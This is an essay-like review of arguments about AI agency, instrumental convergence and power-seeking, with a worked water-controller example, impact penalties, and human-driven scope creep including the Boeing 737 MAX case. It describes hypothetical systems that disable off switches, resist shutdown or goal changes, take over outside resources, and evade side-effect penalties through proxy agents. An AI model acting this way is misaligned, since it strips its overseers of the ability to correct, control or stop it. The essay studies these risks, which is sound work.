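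| Version of the controller | Response to the reversed valve | Agent by this test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules, advice only | Keeps giving the old advice | No |
| Fixed rules, moves the valve | Keeps sending the old command | No |
| Relearns nightly from the resulting pressure, advice only | Soon advises the opposite setting | Yes |
| Relearns nightly from the resulting pressure, moves the valve | Soon sends the opposite command | Yes |

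In both pairs, the answer depends on whether the controller learns from the consequences, not on whether it is connected to the valve. This complicates Karnofsky's distinction, because an adviser that learns from results can be an agent before anyone connects it to a valve.

An adviser can also act through the people it advises. Other researchers had suggested scoring a recommendation system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing from changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how developers obtain the model. If they fit it to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and then the recommendations, so the system adapts to its own influence on people. Similarly, if the dispatcher starts to accept only suggestions with a red warning, an adviser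 that learns from his reactions will show more red warnings.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where the researcher draws its boundary. A thermostat with fixed settings isn't an agent, but the thermostat and its design process together are, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater had cooled the room. The same is true of both fixed-rule controllers in the table. The choice of variables matters too, since a researcher who records the flow through the valve but not the pressure could conclude that the flow is the controller's goal. A controller built on a language model might count as an agent without any retraining if it reversed its commands after reading a note that the valve worked backwards.

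### Adoption since 2025

Yudkowsky still holds his view, but now puts more emphasis on training and customer demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that AI companies are pursuing agents because their users want them.

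Large companies are adopting them. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent in 2025. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. IDM also reports shares by function, from 12 per cent in IT to 3 per cent in manufacturing. The manufacturing figure may be low partly because many respondents work for companies that don't manufacture anything.

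The rise fits Gwern's prediction, but it doesn't show that competition was the cause or that companies removed people from the approval step. Only 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI reported that it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, although 32 per cent had expected this in the previous survey. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, so any large advantage from agents had not yet appeared in that figure. One respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and these costs reduce any savings on salaries.

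McKinsey's survey gives only indirect evidence about whether buyers also pay for predictability. Chatbots, which mostly act only when prompted, remain the most widely scaled kind of AI. 47 per cent of respondents have scaled them, compared with about 20 per cent for agents. Chatbots have also been on the market longer, so buyers' caution may explain only part of the gap.

Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 respondents, about 6 per cent, who attributed at least a twentieth of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. They were more than twice as likely as the others to be scaling agents other than coding agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. Well-run companies may do all of these things, so the pattern doesn't prove that the checks pay for themselves,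 but it does suggest that companies can adopt agents and keep some human approval. A water company, for example, might let its controller adjust the hill's valves without approval, but require a dispatcher to approve changes to the pumping schedule.

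## The view that a local goal gives a system reason to control more

Competition may explain why a water company lets its controller turn the hill's valves without waiting for a dispatcher, but not why the controller would go on to operate valves in the next district when its task is still to keep the pressure steady on one hill. Some writers think the task itself supplies the reason, because control over more of the surroundings helps with almost any goal, including a small and harmless one. On this view, a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal will tend to acquire more control unless something makes the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Wider control would then be an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal.

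### Chess, coffee and milk

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example was a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess while switched off, so if it chooses actions by how much chess they lead to, it will act to stay on. More computing power would also help it play, and its goal does not restrict whose computers it may use. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He was arguing for careful design, and his argument leaves open how hard these drives are to counteract.

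Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a much shorter task as an example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A robot fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so the errand gives it a reason to disable its off switch. The robot only has to foresee that it can't deliver the coffee once it is off, and doesn't need to fear death.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a similar errand but reaches the opposite conclusion. A superintelligent system's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own intelligence or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. Gallow and Russell can both be right. Disabling a switch might take a second and save the errand, whereas building a laboratory takes years. Whether a detour is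 worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes and how much it improves the result.

The best-known form of the general argument is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

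Bostrom considers a case close to the water company's, in which a superintelligence's goal concerns only a small region of space, such as its home planet. The system would still have a reason to gather resources from outside, because it could use them to work out better ways of running the region and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but if each also took fewer resources to acquire, the system might keep expanding indefinitely.

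Bostrom was describing an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. He added that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that can't do it easily. A pressure controller can't, at least at first, and its situation is simple enough to calculate.

### What an extra valve is worth

The British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby gave an older reason why a regulator may need more responses than it has. His *law of requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), holds that to keep an outcome constant, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance. Suppose that twenty kinds of disturbance can reach the hill, that the controller has five valve settings, and that under any one setting each disturbance would produce a different pressure. The controller must use at least one setting for four or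 more disturbances, so at least four different pressures remain possible, whichever settings it chooses.

The company could find the extra responses the law requires on the hill itself, by fitting finer valves or building a larger tank that absorbs the dips before they reach the taps. Control over the neighbouring district becomes attractive when it is cheaper than these local improvements.

An invented calculation shows how far the controller would extend its control. Four outside sources disturb the pressure on the hill: the neighbour's reservoir, the factory, the interruptions in pumping and the morning showers. Engineers can measure each disturbance by its variance, the average squared distance from the target pressure. If the sources are independent, their variances add up. Here they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10.

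The controller earns one point for each unit of variance it removes and loses a fixed number of points for each source it takes over. Taking over a source removes all the variance it contributes, so the best policy is to take over every source whose variance is greater than that fixed number.

| Price per source | Sources taken over | Variance left | Points gained, after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
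| 1.5 | Reservoir, factory, pumping | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | All four | 0 | 8 |
| 3.5 (0.5 plus a penalty of 3) | Reservoir | 6 | 0.5 |

The controller leaves the showers alone when controlling them would deduct 1.5 points from its score and add only 1. If a new communication network cuts the deduction to 0.5, it takes over the showers too, perhaps by setting tariffs. If the designers then add a penalty of 3 points for every outside source, it keeps only the reservoir. The goal is the same in all three cases, so somebody who knew the goal but not the deductions could not tell how much the controller would take over.

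The controller's score also has to include the price of taking over a source. The company pays for the cables and sensors, but if the designers score the controller on pressure alone, this expense doesn't lower its score, so it would take over even a source with a variance of 0.01.

Wider control also makes staying in operation more valuable. If switched off, the controller would lose 4.5 points at the higher price and 8 at the lower price. So if it compares the consequences of letting a dispatcher switch it off, it has more reason to avoid this after expanding.

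A controller has reason to take over more sources of disturbance when they coincide, as they often do in practice. For example, a factory's shift may start just as households are showering. Suppose the controller takes over a source only if doing so reduces the variance by more than 1.5. If two sources each have a variance of 1 and are independent, it leaves both alone, because removing either reduces the variance by only 1. If they rise and fall exactly together, their deviations add up before squaring, so their combined variance is 4 (the square of 1 + 1). Removing one then reduces the variance from 4 to 1, so the controller takes it over.

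The other complication is that each extension can expose the controller to new disturbances, as in the self-setting perimeter. Suppose that controlling the neighbour's valves removes a variance of 4, but burst pipes in the neighbouring district then disturb the hill with a variance of 2. Taking over those pipes would expose the hill to disturbances from a third district with a variance of 1, and each further disturbance would be half as large as the last. The first step gains 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0.5. If a step must gain more than 1.5 points to be worthwhile, the controller stops after one step. If it must gain more than 0.5, the controller stops after two. For the expansion to go on for ever, this threshold would have to keep falling towards zero, which is also the condition in Bostrom's argument.

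These arguments concern what would serve the goal, and whether training produces systems that act on such reasons is an empirical question. The benefit of more control in the calculation is also limited, because no controller can remove more than the 10 units of variance that exist. If a goal had no upper limit, such as playing as much chess as possible, more control would keep helping.

### A theorem about options

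The calculation covers one goal, but researchers have also tried to prove results about goals in general. They usually state these in terms of power because, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019).

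Their model is a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe choices over time. The world has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent can take actions that lead to other states, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function*, which represents the goal, gives every state a score. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later scores count. When γ is near 0, the agent ignores almost everything beyond the next step, and when it is near 1, distant scores count almost as much as immediate ones. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total score.

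Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the ability to achieve many different goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the best total that the agent could earn for the goal *R* if it started in *s*. The formula subtracts the score for *s* itself because the agent is already there and can't change that score. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into a score per step. POWER is therefore the average, over many randomly drawn goals, of how well the agent could do from *s* if it acted perfectly.

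If every state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average score. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, it has 9/10. Each extra option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

The central proof works by exchanging scores. Suppose the water controller must end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, or holding the pressure low, medium or high. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, each of which is a reward function. "Off" has the highest score in 6 of them, and a running state has the highest score in the other 18. Whenever "off" has the highest score, exchanging its score with that of "low", "medium" or "high" produces a reward function that favours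 staying on. An agent that maximises its long-run average score would therefore avoid shutdown for three quarters of these reward functions. With a hundred running states, the share would be 100 in 101.

Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for any environment with certain symmetries. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid states they can never leave, which often include shutdown. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

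Applying this theorem to the water company takes much further argument, because the controller's designers don't pick one of the 24 reward functions at random. They choose one, perhaps with "medium" at the top, and anyone can examine it directly. Turner and colleagues say that their results apply to individual reward functions, but only in the sense that most rearrangements of any given function favour power, and the original might be an exception. If the designers score "switched off on a dispatcher's order" exactly as highly as "medium", the controller gains nothing by resisting. If they score it slightly higher by mistake, the controller has a reason to get itself switched off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

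The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally and can see its whole environment. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings and that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner later became more cautious about that step, and suggested that the theorems are more informative about a system that plans with an internal goal than about optimal policies for the reward used in training. The distinction matters because training uses reward to adjust a system, and the trained system needn't adopt that reward as its goal.

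More power isn't always better, even for perfect players. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, yet the first move is best for only a third of the goals. For the rest it is a detour, as it would be for Gallow's system to improve itself before fetching the milk. Turner had earlier corrected a stronger version of his claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called one of the links he had shown "a bit tautological".

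### Useful to have, costly to seek

Gallow's more general objection is that the convergence thesis combines the claim that power or resources would be useful to an agent that had them with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. In the water calculation, control of the showers is worth 1 point regardless of what the controller must give up to get it, and the controller seeks control only when that means giving up less than 1 point.

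Some people reply that any action would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This answer is good when nobody knows the agent's goal, but it is weaker for the water controller, because its designers chose the score and may have left most of the downsides out of it.

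Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that, given any two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. So in a simple choice, it is as likely to prefer acquiring resources as leaving them alone. When the agent has more than two actions to choose from, or chooses in several stages, Gallow finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose actions that offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

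A pressure controller, though, has a specific task rather than random desires. Its task is to keep one quantity predictable, which gives it a direct reason to prefer actions that reduce uncertainty on the hill. The water example therefore doesn't depend on a theorem about most goals. For the same reason, it shows little about a translator or a milk-delivery system, whose tasks give them no standing reason to suppress what happens elsewhere.

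The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar distinction and also distinguishes a third claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help him with many goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that countries may seek power without destroying all their competitors.

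This criticism weakens the prediction of human extinction more than it weakens the scenario of the water network. The company can lose its ability to run the network by hand after the controller has taken over four sources of disturbance, and none of those steps requires the controller to aim for world power. Thorstad's bank example still applies on this smaller scale, because a controller that also gave weight to the neighbouring district's water supply would sometimes leave the valves alone.

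An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, shows what happens without that weight. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent earns a score for the state of each one and moves resources between them. The agent has no reason to avoid draining regions that don't affect its score, and it prefers to drain them if the resources would earn more elsewhere. For a controller scored only on the hill, the neighbour's reservoir is such a region. Thorstad remarks that some of the threats in these models have simple technical fixes. The obvious fix here is to include the reservoir in the score, but that would not protect anything else the designers left out.

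Thorstad also objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, although the designers' choices largely determine how systems behave. A related complaint is that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario of Russell's, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that GPT-4o can recognise the moral objection, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do over a long task. It also doesn't extend to a system like a purpose-built pressure regulator, which has no moral knowledge to draw on.

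There is also a dispute about whether a system has reason to stop people from changing its goal. Suppose a controller has the goal of steady high pressure, and the council orders low pressure in a dry summer. On Bostrom's account, the controller has a reason to prevent the change, since it would no longer pursue high pressure if its goal changed. Gallow's results support him on this point. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The company can avoid the question by making the target an input that the council sets, so that following the new order is part of the goal from the start.

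### Goals that end

If the boundary depends on the goal and on what the system must give up to gain access, designers can try to adjust either one. The simplest proposal is a deadline. Suppose that connecting the neighbour's valve loses 30 points once and then earns 1 point a day. A controller that counts only today's pressure would never connect it, but one that counts the whole year would gain 335 points. This supports Drexler's idea of dividing long tasks into short ones. Turner and colleagues' model also supports it. In their example, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to choose the side with more options if all the states' scores come from the same random distribution.

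A deadline does less to limit a system's reason to control more if the system already has the access. If the installer's single login also reaches the neighbour's valves, using them takes no extra effort, and even a one-day controller gains by doing so on its first morning. The period over which developers judge the controller also matters. If they compare several versions of a one-day controller and keep the one with the best record over a year, they may select one that happens to leave useful connections open, even though no version planned beyond midnight.

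Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee shows that even a short task gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown until the task is done. A goal with a small, fixed target can also lead to large actions. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check its checks, because each test makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if testing had some drawback or it had something better to do. A controller told to keep Tuesday's pressure within a band could likewise keep adding sensors to become more certain of succeeding, though even a small penalty for adding them would be enough to stop it.

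### Goals that are good enough

Another proposal is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any result meeting a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The company might tell its controller to bring the variance down to 3 or less. Taking over the reservoir and the factory would meet this target, since they account for 7 of the 10 units of variance.

But wider plans meet the threshold as well. There are 16 possible combinations of the four sources, counting the choice to take none. Five of them remove at least 7 units:

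- the reservoir and the factory
- the reservoir, the factory and the pumping
- the reservoir, the factory and the showers
- the reservoir, the pumping and the showers
- all four sources

A satisficer that picks one of these at random will take control of three or more sources four times out of five. Turner later proved a related result, that satisficers of this kind also tend to seek power for most variations of a goal, because the side with more options usually contains more adequate plans.

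Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises a different problem. A satisficer's goal does not rule out rebuilding itself as a maximiser, an agent that looks for the best possible result. If some plan would reach the threshold, a capable maximiser would reach it too, so the rebuilding counts as good enough. It may even be one of the easier adequate plans to find. The argument shows that the satisficer's goal permits this, not that the satisficer would do it. The practical reply to both problems is to have the controller choose the adequate plan that uses the least access, which requires a way to measure access.

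### Charging for side effects

The penalty of 3 in the water calculation is a crude measure, because somebody has to list the outside sources in advance. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a more general one, called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers give the system some auxiliary goals unrelated to its task. Before each action, the system estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to the size of that change, whether the ability rises or falls. In small simulated worlds, the researchers found that this led to cautious behaviour even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random.

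For the water controller, the auxiliary goals might be to fill the neighbour's reservoir, to slow the factory's intake and to cut the pumping bill. Suppose its ability to achieve these goals is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and connecting the neighbour's valves would change the figures to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The changes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.3. If the designers multiply this average by 10, the controller receives a penalty of 3 for connecting the valves, without the designers having to write a rule about them.

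This works only for changes that show up in the auxiliary goals, and only for actions that the system takes itself. If an engineer connects the valve, the controller incurs no penalty. Once the valve is connected, the controller would keep its new abilities even if it did nothing, so it incurs no further penalty for keeping them. Giving the valve back would lower the figures by as much as connecting it raised them, so it would incur a penalty of 3 points. Designers could avoid this by penalising only increases.

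A capable system might also get around the measure. In his talk, Omohundro suggests that a system with a built-in revulsion against modifying itself could build proxy agents to do what it cannot do itself. Similarly, a controller penalised for its own abilities might have another program operate the valves. The designers would then have to count that program's abilities as the controller's own.

They also have to choose the multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the controller takes over only the reservoir, as in the last row of the table, and people at the top of the hill complain. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty is 0.3, which brings the total deduction for each takeover to 0.8 including the basic 0.5, and the controller takes over all four sources. An engineer could stop the complaints just by lowering the multiplier.

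## The view that people widen the scope themselves, step by step

When an engineer lowers a penalty to stop the complaints on the hill, the engineer's decision widens the controller's scope. The controller does not need to have a goal. It could follow fixed rules and learn nothing from the results, in which case it would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' causal test. The operators could still connect it to the neighbour's valves, the factory's intake, the pumps and the tariffs, with a good reason each time.

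This explanation doesn't require planning, hidden aims or advanced AI, and much of the research behind it is about chemical plants, ferries, databases and aircraft. It still has to explain why people keep extending a system in the same direction, why they don't notice how far they have gone, and why they can't simply go back.

### Supervisors who lose their skills

Going back is hard partly because automation changes the people who would have to do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they regard its human operator as unreliable, but leave the operator the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

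The skill of controlling a plant by hand fades without practice. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant has been doing for the past few hours, which an operator learns by running it. Operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than usual, even though their skills have faded.

Watching is no easier. Psychologists had found that even a motivated person can't attend properly for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer also weighs more variables than a person can follow, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. (Researchers have since measured how closely users check the actions of AI agents, a newer version of the same job.)

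Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned to do the work by hand before it was automated, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

Each year without incident on the hill is evidence that the controller is reliable, but it is also another year in which the dispatchers don't practise. The company could therefore lose the ability to run the network without the controller, even if it extended the controller's scope only once. Bainbridge also suggested remedies, such as a short period of manual control in every shift or regular training on a simulator. A company that paid for these could keep both its automation and its skills, so whether the skills are lost depends on whether the company keeps giving them money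 and attention.

### Drift towards an invisible limit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a pessimistic answer in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point that moves inside three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers push them away from bankruptcy, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork, so on average the variations move the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation.

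People notice cost and effort every day, but they usually can't see the safety boundary. Suppose the water company has eight people who can run the network by hand and would need four in an emergency. One leaves each year, and the company doesn't replace them, because the past year was quiet and each unfilled post saves $60,000. For four years this does no harm. In the fifth year the company drops to three and crosses the boundary, but nothing observable happens that day, and the saving looks the same as in the first year.

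Rasmussen thought that safety engineers make this worse when they rely on several layers of protection, because a lapse in one layer has no immediate effect while the others hold. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. People in separate departments had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision seemed sensible to the people who made it, but none of them could see how the decisions combined.

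Bainbridge explains why people lose the ability to go back. Rasmussen's model adds a reason why an organisation under pressure would keep going forward without anybody choosing where it ends up. He doubted that campaigns for more caution would help for long, because the pressures return when the campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it.

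The model is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Someone who knows that the ferry sank can put the boundary in the right place, but an organisation that drifted for years without an accident leaves no report to compare. Organisations also move back from the boundary after a near miss or an inspector's visit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that errors make poorly controlled AI unprofitable, which would also push organisations back, but a valve operator's retirement isn't an error and so wouldn't create that pressure.

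### When an addition makes a different system

Most extensions are harmless, and a company would struggle to carry out repairs if it treated every new valve as a crisis. *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), by the Dutch law and technology scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, offers a way to identify the extensions that matter. Writers on privacy use "function creep" when a system built for one purpose gradually acquires others. For example, the European Union set up the Eurodac fingerprint database to decide which country should handle an asylum application, and later gave police forces access to it.

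Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in a data-processing system's proper activity, which is what people generally take the system to be for. A transformative change makes the activity different in kind, rather than just extending it. The change is contestable because people did not notice it when it happened and so could not argue about it then, which gives them a fair claim to argue about it now.

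On this definition, connecting the neighbour's valves is probably an ordinary extension, since the controller still regulates water in pipes. Setting household tariffs is a different activity, because the controller now influences when people shower. The engineers might see it the other way round, because the neighbour's valves require cables, sensors and a month of work, while the tariff is one more number for the controller to send out. An auditor who ranks extensions by how much new equipment they need would examine the valves closely and hardly look at the tariffs.

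Function creep isn't always bad. A tariff that flattens the morning peak may save the city from building a new reservoir. Residents might have voted for it, but Koops's point is that nobody asked them. The concept also doesn't cover dependence, such as the factory's once it has scrapped its storage tank, because the controller's own activity doesn't change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In one closely investigated case, engineers widened the scope of an automatic function that contained no AI. Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its new engines used less fuel, but they were larger and made the aircraft unstable in certain critical situations. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer that monitored the angle of attack,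 the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which a pilot steadily tightens the turn. It then modified the software for low speeds, where the nose tended to pitch up at high angles of attack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The review's leader, a former chairman of America's accident investigation board, asked in his covering letter whether poor communication was partly responsible for the failure to address the change's possible side effects.

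*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, quotes Boeing's internal notes from 2013. Employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed.

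Training was expensive for the airlines. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft. Level B can be a lesson on a computer, while level E requires a full flight simulator or an actual aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than level B. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed this goal among the project's open risks and mentioned a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary.

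Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accept that it was technically accurate to call MCAS an extension of Speed Trim, and that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new. But the international reviewers quoted by the committee found that this information went in pieces to "disconnected groups", so the FAA had difficulty recognising what the system could do. The reviewers believe that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

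In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing knew this but didn't tell the FAA or the airlines.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. In both crashes, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, a trade-press account of the international review, MCAS relied on a single such sensor, and nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.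 The Indonesian investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim.

The FAA's Changed Product Rule requires a new assessment only of the parts of an existing design that a change affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The reviewers judged that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems or the limits of the people who operate those systems.

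MCAS had no aim of its own, and on both flights it did what its designers had designed it to do with the reading it received. People had widened its scope, and those who should have checked the wider version never saw it as a whole. The case strongly supports the explanation in these respects but fits it less well in others. Boeing made a few substantial changes during development and presented them as small, so nobody approved a long series of small steps. The harm came from a faulty sensor within two years of certification, without a slow loss of skill. The staff who chose the Speed Trim description had a commercial reason to make the change inconspicuous, so at least part of what Koops calls imperceptible resulted from people's choices. Committee staff found it difficult to know whether the manual entries were missing because Boeing had meant to deceive or because it had judged badly.

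A water company could do the same thing innocently. If it applied to the regulator to add automatic tariffs and described them as "an addition to pressure control", the description would be true, but the application would go to the department that approves pumps rather than to staff who review prices.

### The arithmetic of small approvals

Many small steps can go wrong even when everyone describes them honestly. Suppose the water company extends its controller twenty times, and each extension independently adds a 0.5 per cent chance per year of a serious failure. The company rejects any extension that adds more than 1 per cent, so it approves all twenty. With all twenty in place, the chance of a year without a serious failure is 0.995^20, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one serious failure is therefore about 9.5 per cent in a single year and 63 per cent over ten years.

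The total passes 1 per cent at the third extension. The reviewer doesn't notice, because the rule applies only to the new extension, not to the sum.

The yearly risk depends on whether the extensions fail independently. If all twenty fail only when one shared sensor fails, the yearly chance stays at 0.5 per cent, but they all fail at once. More often, extensions interfere with each other. A new pumping schedule, for example, may be safe on its own but dangerous under a particular tariff. Twenty extensions form 190 pairs, and the last column of the table shows the yearly risk if each pair adds a further 0.05 per cent, a tenth of what a single extension adds.

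| Extensions | Pairs | Yearly risk, extensions alone | Yearly risk, with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 45 | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5% | 17.7% |

A reviewer who examined each extension on its own would pass all twenty, but one who also counted the new pairs that come with each extension would reject the twelfth, which adds 1.05 per cent.

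The company may still have been right to approve the extensions. Suppose a serious failure costs $10 million, so that each extension adds an expected loss of $50,000 a year, and suppose each saves $80,000 a year. Twenty extensions then save $1.6 million a year and add an expected loss of $1 million. If each extension is worthwhile and the extensions don't affect one another, all twenty together are worthwhile too, and a 9.5 per cent risk may be acceptable in return for a cheaper water supply.

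The pairs change this result. Each adds an expected loss of $5,000, so 190 of them add $950,000 and leave the company $350,000 a year worse off than if it had never extended the controller. It should have stopped at the sixth or seventh extension, when it would have been $105,000 a year better off. A large total is therefore not enough to support the argument against small approvals. The steps must also interact, or the city must have a limit on the total risk it will bear, or each step must make the system harder to withdraw. The water network probably meets all of these conditions, but an office that lets a program sort twenty kinds of letter might meet none.

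### Reviewing the total and letting permissions expire

The obvious remedy is to review the system's total scope as well as the latest addition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended that aircraft regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew, with more scrutiny for changes that have larger effects. It also recommended criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the latest safety rules and the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

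If the water company limited the total yearly risk from all its extensions to 1 per cent, it could have only two of the twenty. To keep all twenty, its engineers would have to make each one about ten times safer. The company would either give up most of the savings or spend a good part of them on safety.

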